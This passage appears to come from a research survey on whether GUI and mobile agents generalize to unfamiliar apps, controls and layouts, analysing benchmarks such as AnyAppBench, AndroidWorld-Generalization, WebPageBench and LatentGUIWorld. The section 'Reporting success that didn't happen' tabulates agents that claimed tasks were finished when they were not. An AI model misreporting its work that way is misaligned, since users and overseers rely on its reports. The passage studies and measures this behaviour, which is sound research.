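| UI-Venus-7B | Interface-trained | 25.1% | 22.5% | −2.6 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro, a general model, lost the most points, so narrow fine-tuning can't be the whole cause. The number of points lost is more closely related to an agent's starting score than to the kind of agent, partly because an agent that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points. But UI Voyager lost the largest share of its starting score (47%, compared with 36% for Gemini).

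Comparisons within a model family are more informative. MAI-UI-8B, which comes from the Qwen3-VL family, beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 21.8 points on the original apps and by 11.1 points on the new ones. If Qwen3-VL-8B is a fair approximation of the model MAI-UI-8B was trained from, about half of the benefit of interface training carried over to the new apps, where knowing only the positions of AndroidWorld's buttons would not have helped.

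The 72-billion-parameter models don't show the same pattern. UI-Venus-Navi-72B scored slightly lower than the general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on both sets of apps, but its score dropped less from one set to the other. On the newly written tasks, its score dropped more (16.4 points against Qwen's 12.5).

Two other configurations used Gemini or GPT-5.1 to plan and a version of UI-Venus to choose where to tap. Adding UI-Venus cut Gemini's loss on inherited tasks from 29.0 points to 12.8, but increased it on newly written tasks from 20.1 points to 27.3. The result on inherited tasks alone would suggest that Gemini often planned the right action in a new app but tapped the wrong place.

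### Did UI Voyager learn the test?

On the original apps, UI Voyager finished 53.9% of the inherited tasks but only 23.2% of the newly written ones, while Gemini finished 81.1% and 79.0%. UI Voyager may have done worse on the new tasks because it had learned AndroidWorld's tasks as well as its apps, which is plausible given its training.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Voyager*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on more than 7,000 tasks made by changing details such as times, quantities and files in AndroidWorld's own templates. In the first stage, models attempted the tasks, a program discarded the failed attempts, and the team fine-tuned UI-Voyager on the successful ones. Three rounds of this raised its AndroidWorld score from 37% to 73%. In the second stage, the program compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to find screens that appeared in both but led to different actions.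 The team then trained the model to take the action from the successful attempt, which raised the score to 81.0%.

So UI Voyager trained on the same kinds of task, in the same apps, that are in AndroidWorld. Lin and colleagues describe the training set openly and say that they considered only AndroidWorld. The random details prevented the model from memorising answers, but it could still learn where each app's controls are and which steps each type of task needs. Both would count as skill in its AndroidWorld score.

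The gap between 53.9% and 23.2% is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Tran and colleagues also publish each agent's results app by app, and averaging those results gives different figures for the original apps.

| Agent | Source of figures | Inherited tasks | Newly written tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI Voyager-4B | Summary table | 53.9% | 23.2% | 30.7 |
| UI Voyager-4B | Average of app tables | 58.0% | 30.3% | 27.7 |
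| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Summary table | 81.1% | 79.0% | 2.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Average of app tables | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.3 |

By the second calculation, Gemini also does much worse on the newly written tasks, and the contrast between the two agents nearly disappears. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its two lists of templates differ on which ones came from AndroidWorld (one labels recording an income as inherited, the other as new), so the two sets of figures may be based on different groupings of the tasks.

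Some of the newly written tasks are also hard for every agent. In AndroidWorld's expense app, Gemini finished 93.3% of the inherited tasks but 13.3% of the new ones, which include attaching a receipt and moving money between wallets. The averages also give runs unequal weight. Notes has only one newly written template, so each agent's score on new tasks in a notes app is based on three runs, yet it counts as much as a maps score based on 21.

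The losses from changing the app agree more closely between tables. On inherited tasks, the app tables show losses of about 30 points for Gemini, 20 for UI Voyager and 4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These are similar in size to the losses in the summary table and in the same order.

Testing Qwen3-VL-4B in AnyAppBench would show what UI Voyager's training added on each set of apps. Qwen3-VL-8B is only a rough substitute because it is twice the size, but UI Voyager outscored it on inherited tasks in new apps, 28.6% to 17.7%. Some of what UI Voyager learned from AndroidWorld therefore seems to work in other apps.

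The contacts apps show the opposite. UI Voyager, the interface-trained model, finished 21 of 30 runs in Google Contacts, the original app it had practised on, and 1 of 120 in the four new ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, finished 7 of 30 and 13 of 120. A model that relied on the original app's layout would be expected to produce results like UI Voyager's. But contacts is the most extreme category. In to-do lists, UI Voyager finished more of the inherited tasks in two of the new apps (88.9% in each) than in the original (77.8%). Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also a general model, fell nearly as steeply in contacts, from 18 of 30 to 8 of 120.

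The saved runs could provide better evidence by showing whether UI Voyager's failed taps in the new contacts apps cluster where Google Contacts puts its buttons.

### Written sub-goals barely helped

An agent might fail in a new app because it can't work out the task's steps or can't find the controls. To help with the steps, Tran and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task. They gave Gemini only the instruction, so the list was the same for every app and mentioned no buttons or positions. Five agents then tried the tasks with and without the lists.

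| Kinds of app | Without sub-goals | With sub-goals | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, files, maps, contacts, clocks | 37.8% | 40.9% | 265 | 193 |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars | 18.3% | 14.8% | 137 | 238 |

Each change is statistically significant on its own, but together they nearly cancel out. Across all 5,165 pairs of runs, 402 results improved and 431 got worse, a net loss of 0.6 percentage points with a flip rate of 16%. McNemar's statistic for the combined counts is about 0.9, far from significant.

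In the first group, the sub-goals helped more on the original apps (6.2 points) than on the new ones (2.3 points). This widened the gap between them, though chance could explain the increase. Tran and colleagues conclude that the lists help agents carry out a task they can already match to the interface, but don't supply what they lack in an unfamiliar one. The results for contacts fit this conclusion, as success rose by 22 points in Google Contacts and fell by 15 in Simple Contacts Pro SE.

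The lists may also have been poor. A plan written without seeing the app can leave out a step the app requires or include one it doesn't have. Ishmam and Marino's plans worked much better, but a person had corrected each one while doing the task. If an agent fails both with and without a list, the experiment can't show whether the agent needed a better plan or better grounding.

### Why the failure labels settle little

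Tran and colleagues also tried to sort the failed runs by cause, using six labels: planning, grounding, a mixture of the two, a fault in the agent's software, a fault in the app or the test, and unknown. Gemini-3.1-Pro labelled 4,529 failures, Qwen3-VL-30B labelled almost all of the same ones, and people labelled a separate sample of 559, with some overlap.

Gemini chose the same label as the person 45.1% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the team also reports Cohen's kappa:

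κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini's κ with the human labels was 0.277, which implies about 24% agreement by chance. Qwen's agreement with the human labels was lower, at 36.4% (κ = 0.133). The two models agreed with each other on only 25.9% of failures (κ = 0.056), barely above chance. Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed most to grounding and software faults.

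When the labels were reduced to two groups, one for planning or grounding and one for everything else, Gemini's labels matched the human labels 75.3% of the time. According to Gemini's labels, planning and grounding caused 79.5% of failures on the original apps and 75.2% on the new ones. A quarter of the labels are probably wrong, so that difference is too small to trust.

The human labels are a better guide, but each failure received only one label, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. The labelers attributed 35% of failures to grounding and 27% to planning. Neither label shows whether the agent relied on a shortcut. "Grounding", for example, covers both an agent that taps where the button used to be and one that misreads an icon.

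### Are the new apps simply harder?

The new apps may be harder to use regardless of what an agent has learned. A person checked that every task was possible, but Tran and colleagues don't report people's success rates or completion times in each app. The new apps could also be unusual because Tran and colleagues selected for varied designs and dropped apps that were too similar to one another.

Averaging the app tables over all 13 agents and both sets of tasks gives these success rates.

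| Kind of app | Original | New |
|---|---|---|
| To-do lists | 40% | 27% |
| Notes | 38% | 25% |
| Finance | 33% | 20% |
| Music | 34% | 20% |
| Calendars | 32% | 19% |
| Messages | 74% | 65% |
| Files | 48% | 45% |
| Maps | 33% | 36% |
| Contacts | 70% | 31% |
| Clocks | 83% | 53% |

Performance was better on the original apps in nine of the ten categories, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time if each category were equally likely to go either way. A few odd apps are therefore unlikely to have caused the whole drop, but this result doesn't show whether the other apps were harder or just less familiar.

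The two largest losses are in contacts and clocks, where Google makes the original app. Google's apps may be easier to use than the alternatives, or the models may have seen more pictures and descriptions of them in training. Either could explain losses in a general model that nobody had tuned on AndroidWorld.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contacts results well. Gemini finished all 30 of its runs in Google Contacts and 104 of 120 in the new apps, so a capable agent could do most of the tasks, but the weaker agents, both general and interface-trained, mostly couldn't. They may have known one common layout well enough to use it but lacked the broader skill to work out another.

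In other apps, every agent did poorly. In the music player SicMu Neo, all 13 agents scored exactly 20% on the inherited tasks, as they would if they all completed the same one of the five tasks and failed the other four. General and interface-trained agents failed equally often, so a habit learned in fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause. The app may be very hard to operate, or some of the automatic checks may be wrong.

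A few results look more like technical faults. Gemini and GPT-5.1 failed all 30 of their runs in the clock app Chrono, although Qwen3-VL-8B finished 18. Gemini finished 28 when UI-Venus chose where to tap. Leaving Chrono out would raise Gemini's average on inherited tasks in new apps by only about 1.5 points, so the Chrono failures don't explain the overall loss.

Timing people in each app would be a simple way to measure difficulty. A stronger check would be to train one copy of a base model on each set of apps and test both copies on both sets, as Ishmam and Marino did with designs 1 and 5.

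### The same app with another person's data

An app can also look different because its contents have changed. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (October 2026) filled copies of the same simulated apps with posts, orders and other items chosen to suit different users. The buttons and menus worked the same way in every copy.

Six agents each completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks. Each agent's success rate differed by at most 9.3 percentage points between its best and worst user. But each agent succeeded for every user on only 16.7% to 25.8% of the tasks, so the agents completed many tasks for some users and failed them for others. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

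The agents also scored 7 to 15 points lower on screens whose contents depended on the user, where they often chose the wrong item. This isn't necessarily a sign of brittleness, since picking one post out of a list may be harder than pressing a standard menu button.

Park and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these apps. Supervised training raised its overall success from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding reinforcement learning that compared attempts across different users' data raised the two figures to 64.5% and 27.5%, on users who were not in the training set.

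## Reinforcement learning tested on unseen tasks and apps

Tran and colleagues tested finished agents, so they couldn't control which apps each agent had trained on. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) controlled at least the last stage of training in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*. They took UI-TARS-7B-SFT, which works from screenshots and had learned mainly from recorded actions, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on some AndroidWorld tasks. They then tested it on three sets of tasks, each less similar to the training tasks than the one before.

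### Why a reward might help

An agent that learns from recordings sees only the screens in them, so a mistake may take it to an unfamiliar screen, where another mistake is more likely. If mistakes don't spread, an agent with error rate ε takes about *H*ε wrong steps in a task of *H* steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) gives the standard worst case, in which that number can grow in proportion to *H*²ε. In a 20-step task with a 1% error rate, the agent takes 0.2 wrong steps on average if mistakes don't spread, and about 2 if every step after the first mistake also goes wrong.

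In online reinforcement learning, the agent trains by operating live software. It makes mistakes and encounters pop-ups and slow pages, and it can learn to recover from them. That skill could help it in a new app.

But the reward doesn't depend on how the agent found the right button. Gu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task eight times. A script checks the phone after each attempt and gives a reward *R* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Every step of the attempt then gets the same credit:

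*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each step of a successful attempt gets a credit of about 1.7 and each step of a failed one gets about −0.6. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely. An attempt that succeeded by clicking the corner where "Save" always appears gets the same credit as one that succeeded by reading the label. AndroidWorld varies names and dates but doesn't rearrange the apps, so clicking that corner continues to lead to rewards.

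Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary rewards make agents overfit to the coordinates and element sizes in their current data. Their evidence is that their reward for spreading guesses across the screen was low when the reward for accuracy was high. That would happen even if agents didn't overfit, because accurate guesses for one instruction must all land on the same element.

*GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes "overconfident" agents that keep clicking coordinates from an outdated layout after the interface changes. Its definition of overconfidence covers any wrong guess to which the model gave at least the average probability for its group, wherever the guess lands, so it can't show how often the old layout caused the error.

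### Three distances from training

AndroidWorld has 116 task templates, 78 of which can produce tasks with different details. Gu and colleagues' benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, divides these tasks in three ways. The gains below are in percentage points after 500 training steps. Gu and colleagues also ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older reinforcement learning method, as a check.

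| What is new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain, GRPO | Gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the details | 1,149 from 78 templates | 234 from the same templates | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| The kind of task | 836 from 57 templates in 14 apps | 54 from 18 other templates in the same apps | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| The app | 905 from 62 templates in 12 apps | 48 from 16 templates in 5 other apps | 8.3 | 8.3 |

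Under both methods, the gains were smaller the more the test tasks differed from the training tasks. Success on new kinds of task and new apps levelled off early, while success on the training tasks kept rising.

The paper's abstract gives the first gain as 26.1 points, which makes the contrast look larger, but the 21.8 points in the table are a fairer comparison. The higher figure comes from a 2,000-step run that started with easy tasks and raised the agent's score from 23.0% to 49.1%. The test for that run also used all 116 templates, including 38 that Gu and colleagues had left out of training because their details never change.

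The 8.3-point gain on new apps is uncertain because it amounts to only four tasks out of 48. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the trained agent's score as 27.1%, or 13 tasks, which implies that it completed nine before training. Even if the agent gained four tasks and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The matching PPO result adds some support, but it comes from the same 48 tasks, half of which are in one recipe app, Broccoli.

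The three tests also use different tasks. Gu and colleagues balanced the numbers of easy, medium and hard templates, but tasks with the same label can still differ in difficulty.

They also looked at templates that the agent failed before training and completed afterwards, and matched each one to a skill it could have learned elsewhere. For example, the agent had practised searching for recipes that contained a given ingredient, and it later used search to find recipes by name and delete them. This could be a general skill, but the search box stays in the same place in the recipe app, so a memorised position would also help with the new task. Only the split by app removes that help, and the gain was smallest on that split. Both a position shortcut and legitimate knowledge of particular apps, such as which menu contains a setting, would produce this pattern.

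More varied training may narrow the gap. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) kept the number of training runs at 2,000 but drew them from a wider range of environments, which improved performance on held-out AndroidWorld tasks. Because the amount of data was fixed, this gain is easier to attribute to variety than the gain in TimeWarp from training on several designs.

### Comparing reward with imitation

Gu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 26.1 points. Their supervised baseline is the same agent before that training, so the comparison shows only that practice on AndroidWorld helps. Imitation also produced large gains there in UI-Voyager's first stage. GTA1's gain on spatial instructions is also hard to credit to reward alone, because its training data changed too. A fair test would train two copies of one agent on the same tasks, one by reward and one on recorded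 successes, and compare them at all three distances.

*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by reporting each training stage separately. Its agents read a text description of the screen as well as the screenshot.

| Stage | AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidWorld, GLM-4.1V-9B | AndroidControl, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidControl, GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6% | 7.7% | – | – |
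| After supervised training | 56.8% | 66.2% | 72.8% | 77.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 80.2% | 71.3% | 73.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about 15 points on AndroidWorld, on top of larger gains from supervised training. Xu and colleagues plot success on training and test tasks during this stage, but they made the 2,000 training tasks by changing the contents and starting states of AndroidWorld's 116 test tasks. The test curve therefore measures generalization over only the shortest of Gu and colleagues' three distances.

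AndroidControl gives a better idea of how the models did outside the practised tasks. The supervised stages included data from it, but the reinforcement learning stage did not. Neither model improved on AndroidControl during reinforcement learning, and the GLM model's score fell by 3.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance in a test of 8,444 steps. The drop may not reflect a loss of ability, though. AndroidControl marks each action against one recorded action, while Xu and colleagues' reward favoured shorter runs, so an agent that had learned a quicker route could lose marks for taking it.

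### Practising in the new app

If an agent does poorly in an unfamiliar app, developers can let it practise there. Gu and colleagues trained an agent on 12 apps, then gave it eight practice tasks in each of the five test apps. Training a separate copy of the agent for 50 more steps in each app raised the score by 10.4 points, to 37.5%. A single copy that practised in all five apps gained 6.3 points.

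Because the 48 test tasks stayed the same, this result is also evidence about how the distance between training and test apps affects performance. Training for 500 steps in other apps had added four completed tasks, and 50 steps in the app being tested added five more.

The agent practices only eight tasks per app, but it attempts each of them many times. At the main experiment's rate of 16 attempts per training step, it makes 800 attempts in each app over 50 steps.

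The practice and test tasks also came from the same 16 templates, so after practising, the agent faced familiar tasks with new details in a familiar app. Its score of 37.5% measures how well it learns an app from practice. Only the earlier 27.1% measures performance in an app absent from this training, so that is the figure to compare with Tran and colleagues' results, in which 13 agents averaged 46.0% on AndroidWorld's tasks in the original apps and 32.7% in new apps without further training.

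Guo and colleagues added written notes to this kind of practice. Their system, CoAdapt-GUI, compares successful and failed attempts and records procedures, common failures and ways to check that a task is finished. Notes carried over from the training apps can't include app names, button labels or coordinates. The system also updates the model by reinforcement learning. On Gu and colleagues' 48 tasks, it scored 45.0%, compared with 35.0% when it used the notes without the model updates.

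Guo and colleagues then built a harder test, AndroidWorld Plus, in which the practice and test tasks came from different templates. The agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on 12 apps and practised in 13 others, only some of which belonged to app-store categories represented in training.

| What the agent had | All test tasks | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on other apps only | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
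| Notes from the training apps | 43.3% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Practice, updating only the model | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Practice, updating only the notes | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Practice, updating both | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Updating only the model added 10.4 points when practice and test shared templates, but only 1.4 here. The agent may have learned the practised tasks rather than the app, but the comparison is not clean because the two experiments also used different base models and amounts of practice. In new categories the score fell by 3.9 points, though that is only about two tasks.

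The notes helped more, perhaps because advice such as checking that an entry has been saved applies to many tasks. They also helped more than the sub-goals in AnyAppBench, which Gemini wrote without seeing the apps. The notes could also make reinforcement learning possible where the agent had always failed, since GRPO can't improve the agent when every attempt fails and all the rewards are equal. In Chrome, the agent failed every attempt for 11 rounds, until a revised set of notes led to a success in the twelfth.

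In AndroidWorld Plus, practice took 20 rounds and up to 160 attempts per app. A run in one app used 9 to 10 hours of processing time on a high-end graphics chip. The agents practised in emulators that could be reset, since trial and error in a real messaging or banking app could do irreversible damage.

Most real apps also lack a script that checks success. When Gu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on a set of easy tasks, the agent gained 11.5 points, compared with 26.2 with the script. Gemini marked some failed attempts as successes because they looked successful, so the agent was rewarded for them. During training, the gap between the success rates measured by Gemini and by the script widened from 10 to 20 points.

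### Remembering earlier interfaces

Learning a new app can also cause catastrophic forgetting of earlier ones. *CGL* studies this by dividing the apps in AndroidControl into groups that an agent learns one after another, and reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push it towards answers it would rarely give.

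We can follow one early skill through later training in Liu and colleagues' experiment with phone, desktop and web data. These are the accuracies on phone targets with text, where the base model scored 90.2%. SE-GUI and GUI-G² are two ways of rewarding clicks.

| Method | After phone data | After desktop data | After web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick (supervised) | 52.7% | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| GUI-Actor (supervised) | 74.4% | 91.2% | 87.6% |
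| SE-GUI, modified (reinforcement) | 91.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| GUI-G² (reinforcement) | 91.9% | 93.8% | 95.2% |

Only GUI-Actor's method lost accuracy on phones in a later stage, and it lost just 3.6 points. SeeClick's method partly recovered from its early drop. Lin, Yuan and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their reinforcement learning method rose at every stage, from 80.7% to 84.0%.

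Finding labelled text is similar on a phone, a desktop and a web page, so the later stages may have given the models more practice at it. A better test of forgetting would use conflicting interfaces, such as two versions of an app with "Confirm" and "Cancel" swapped. The current tests also measure single clicks, so they don't show whether an agent still remembers the steps of a task in an earlier app.

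The advantage of reinforcement learning depended on the method when screen resolution changed. With both SeeClick's supervised method and GUI-G², a reinforcement learning method, models trained on ordinary screens and then on high-resolution ones scored 16.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, barely above the base model's 16.1%. Liu and colleagues' own reinforcement learning method scored 19.0%, and Lin, Yuan and colleagues' scored 23.1%.

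## Unfamiliar controls: date pickers, dragging and rotation

When a whole app changes, its labels, menus and steps change together, so it is hard to tell which change made the agent fail. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 change a single control instead. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) swaps ordinary web controls, such as date pickers, for other ordinary ones. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes how on-screen objects respond to the mouse.

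### One request, several date pickers

WebPageBench has six mock websites in Russian, including a shop, a hotel search and a rail booking site. In one task, the agent has to find a train from Moscow to St Petersburg on 4 October 2026 and add an economy ticket to the cart. In the original version, the agent opens a calendar and clicks on the day. One variant keeps the same request and conditions for success, but the agent has to enter the date as numbers in the browser's built-in date field.

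A program checks whether the agent succeeded by comparing the page's event log with the task's conditions. Whenever the page registers a choice, it logs an event, such as "date selected", with the date. Every version of the date picker produces the same event. The agent passes only if it meets every condition, so one that buys a ticket at the wrong fare may meet six out of seven and still fail. No model has to judge the result, which avoids the problem Gu and colleagues had when Gemini rewarded failed attempts that looked successful.

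For quantities, the program checks the last matching event in the log, but for most other choices it accepts any matching event. An agent that picked the right date and then accidentally changed it could therefore still pass.

The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants. Twelve variants only switch to a dark theme and five change three controls at once, which leaves 70 that change one working control. To measure an agent's sensitivity to a control, Emelyanov and colleagues define the gap

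Δ = success on the original tasks − success on their variants

The published results combine each agent's results on originals and variants into one score, so they don't show whether screenshot-only agents do worse with a built-in date field than with a popup calendar. The public leaderboard breaks down every agent's score by type of control, but these breakdowns also mix originals and variants. The best agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also reads a list of the page's elements, completed all four tasks classed mainly as date selection and 26 of the 33 classed mainly as setting a counter, such as the number of guests.

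Separate scores for each control would help, but each would rest on few tasks. The hotel site supplies 37 of the variants and, judging by the counts, each alternative hotel control appears in only five of them. Even if an agent completed all five originals and failed all five variants, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Measuring the effect of each control would take several runs or many more tasks per control.

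Even a clear gap could have more than one cause. The built-in field changes the number of actions and the position of the target, and requires the agent to convert "4 October 2026" into the right format. An agent could fail at the conversion even if it hasn't memorised where calendars go.

### Reporting success that didn't happen

The published results do show how often each agent wrongly reported success. These are the counts, out of 152 tasks, for the agents that saw only screenshots.

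| Agent | Completed | Reported as finished | Wrongly reported | Completed but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5-9B | 97 | 87 | 12 | 22 |
| Fara-1.5-27B | 95 | 95 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73 | 75 | 18 | 16 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 64 | 110 | 46 | 0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 51 | 85 | 34 | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 51 | 58 | 14 | 7 |
| EvoCUA-32B, version S1 | 14 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| EvoCUA-32B, version S2 | 12 | 29 | 18 | 1 |

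When OpenCUA-72B reported success, it was wrong 42% of the time, compared with 12% for Fara-1.5-27B. These errors can be missed if only the totals are compared. Fara-1.5-27B completed 95 tasks and reported 95 as finished, but only 84 of the tasks it reported as finished were actually complete.

False reports of success matter because a user may not check a booking that the agent describes as done. But they aren't good evidence of a shortcut, because the software around the model strongly affects how often they occur. When the general model GPT-5.6 Luna ran in OpenManus, it reported every task as finished but completed only 59%. In OpenHands, it wrongly reported success on about 3% of tasks.

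Qwen3.8-27B completed 48.0% of the tasks from screenshots alone and between 73.7% and 76.3% when it also had a list of elements to act on. With the list, the model doesn't need to find a control's coordinates, which probably explains much of the difference. The surrounding software also changed, which may explain some of it.

### Controls that respond in unfamiliar ways

LatentGUIWorld, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, has three pairs of short tasks. The agent gets the same instruction in both versions of a pair, and each version has 150 test cases.

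In the drag task, the agent has to move a coloured shape into the matching grey outline. In the ordinary version, the cursor moves over a fixed scene and the shape follows it exactly. In the other version, the cursor stays at the centre of the screen and the view moves, as in a first-person video game. The shape also moves not far enough or too far, because its sensitivity, *g*, is between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.5. The agent isn't told the value.

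The ten-choice task shows ten identical icons that each reveal a message when the cursor is over them. The agent has to click the icon with a given message. Here too, one version has a free cursor, and the other has a moving view with an unknown sensitivity.

In the rotation task, the agent turns part of a picture until it lines up with the rest, as in some tests that websites use to block bots. In one version the agent drags sideways, and in the other it drags around an outer ring. The agent doesn't know the sensitivity or direction of either control, so the comparison is between two unfamiliar controls. Once the agent releases the mouse button, it can't adjust its answer.

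To place a shape efficiently, the agent has to work out the sensitivity from its own movements. If it moves the mouse 100 pixels and the shape moves 60, *g* is 0.6, so it has to move the mouse 400 pixels to move the shape another 240. It could also succeed without working out *g*, by repeatedly moving the mouse by the remaining distance. If the shape starts 300 pixels from its outline and *g* is 0.6, the distance shrinks to 120 pixels, then 48, 19 and 8. For any *g* in the benchmark's range, each correction at least halves the error. A very low score therefore suggests that the agent didn't look and correct itself, or never recognized that the view was moving, and not just that it estimated *g* badly.

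The drag and ten-choice pairs can't separate the effects of the moving view and the unknown sensitivity because they change together. Testing a moving view with a sensitivity of exactly 1 would separate them. The drag pair also differs in that the moving-view version starts with the outline off the screen in a third of cases.

### Specialised and general agents

These are some of the success rates.

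| Agent | Drag, free cursor | Drag, moving view | Ten-choice, free cursor | Ten-choice, moving view | Rotation, sideways | Rotation, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General* | | | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 65.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.0% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| *Interface-specialised* | | | | | | |
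| Qwen-CUA | 99.3% | 0.7% | 92.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 59.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32.7% | 0.7% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No agent without training on these tasks scored above 6% on the moving-view drag, so the size of each agent's fall from the free-cursor drag mostly reflects how well it did with the free cursor. GUI-Owl, a specialised agent, fell from 59.3% to 0.0%, and Claude Opus 5, a general model, fell from 100% to 0.0%. Because the general model also failed, GUI-Owl's fall is not clear evidence that specialised agents fail outside their training.

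The free-cursor versions separate the two groups better. On ten-choice, five of the six specialised agents scored between 8.0% and 14.7%, close to the 10% expected from one random click on ten icons. They apparently didn't hover over the icons to read the messages. Training data made up mostly of clicks on visible labels could explain this, because it would rarely require an agent to move the cursor just to find something out.

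Specialisation doesn't make the habit inevitable, because Qwen-CUA scored 92.7%. DeepSeek, a general model, scored only 19.3%. Most of the specialised agents are also older or smaller than the leading general models, and Lu and colleagues didn't test the base models they came from. (The one base model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B, is the starting point for their own agent.)

The agents also used different tools. GPT-6 Astra wrote code that could move the mouse and take screenshots, while Claude used Anthropic's standard computer controls. Lu and colleagues gave some specialised agents actions that their usual set lacked. An agent that had never trained with a separate "move" action might not use it, even if it could learn to do so quickly.

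GPT-6 Astra failed partly because it didn't explore. On the first 50 cases of each moving-view task, Lu and colleagues added two sentences to its instructions, telling it to explore the environment before trying to solve the task and that the environment was "egocentric", meaning that the view moves. Success rose from 28 cases to 41 on ten-choice and from 1 to 11 on drag. Both gains are too large to be chance, but it isn't clear which sentence helped. Even with both sentences, the model solved only 22% of the drag cases.

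In the runs Lu and colleagues inspected, agents sometimes acted before seeing the effect of a movement. Some pressed the mouse button without checking how far the view had shifted, or began and released a rotation in a single command. GPT-6 Astra sometimes lined up the picture correctly and then kept turning it.

### An agent that practised on the same controls

Lu and colleagues also trained an agent, LatentLearner-9B, to check a new screenshot after each action. Moving the cursor, pressing the button and releasing it are separate actions. Scripts that adjusted to the feedback produced 24,000 successful recordings, 4,000 for each of the six versions. Supervised fine-tuning on these recordings raised Qwen3.5-9B's overall success rate from 0.1% to 50.0%, with 41.3% on the moving-view drag and 40.7% on moving-view ten-choice. Further reinforcement learning on each pair raised those two scores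 to 92.0% and 75.3%.

This agent had already trained with these controls, in all six versions and over the same ranges of sensitivity. Only the content was new: the ten-choice messages, the pictures to rotate, and the kinds of shape in half of the drag cases. Its scores therefore can't be compared with those of agents seeing the controls for the first time. They are closer to scores on Gu and colleagues' easiest test, in which only the details of a practised task changed.

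Some evidence suggests that the agent learned to respond to what it saw. With a sensitivity of *g*, the ideal mouse movement is 1/*g* times the remaining distance. Across drag cases, the correlation between the agent's movements and this ideal was 0.61 after supervised training and 0.80 after reinforcement learning. A rule tied to fixed positions wouldn't produce these correlations. But the sensitivities came from two separate ranges, so an agent that only distinguished low sensitivity from high would also get a high correlation. Testing the agent at sensitivities of 0.3 and 2 would show whether it had learned a more general rule.

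The training format mattered a good deal. Lu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks with ordinary click and drag commands, so it saw no screenshots mid-movement. It scored 100% on the free-cursor drag but 2.0% on both ten-choice versions, and 19.6% overall. A third copy had the separate actions, but its training recordings showed only one movement before each click, press or release. It scored 27.6% overall. In 46 of its 61 successes on free-cursor ten-choice, it made two or more movements, more than in any recording of that task, so some of its exploring went beyond imitation, though still within a task it had practised.

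Training on the drag and ten-choice pairs and testing on rotation could show whether practice helps with an unfamiliar control. The same action format was also tested on ordinary software screenshots, with separate training for that purpose. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy on five grounding benchmarks was 67.4%, compared with 66.7% for conventional training. That small gain doesn't show that skill with the six puzzle controls carries over to ordinary software.

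### Puzzles with no instructions

General models have done much better on another test of unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) consists of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. It sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can use a few keys, undo a move or select a cell.

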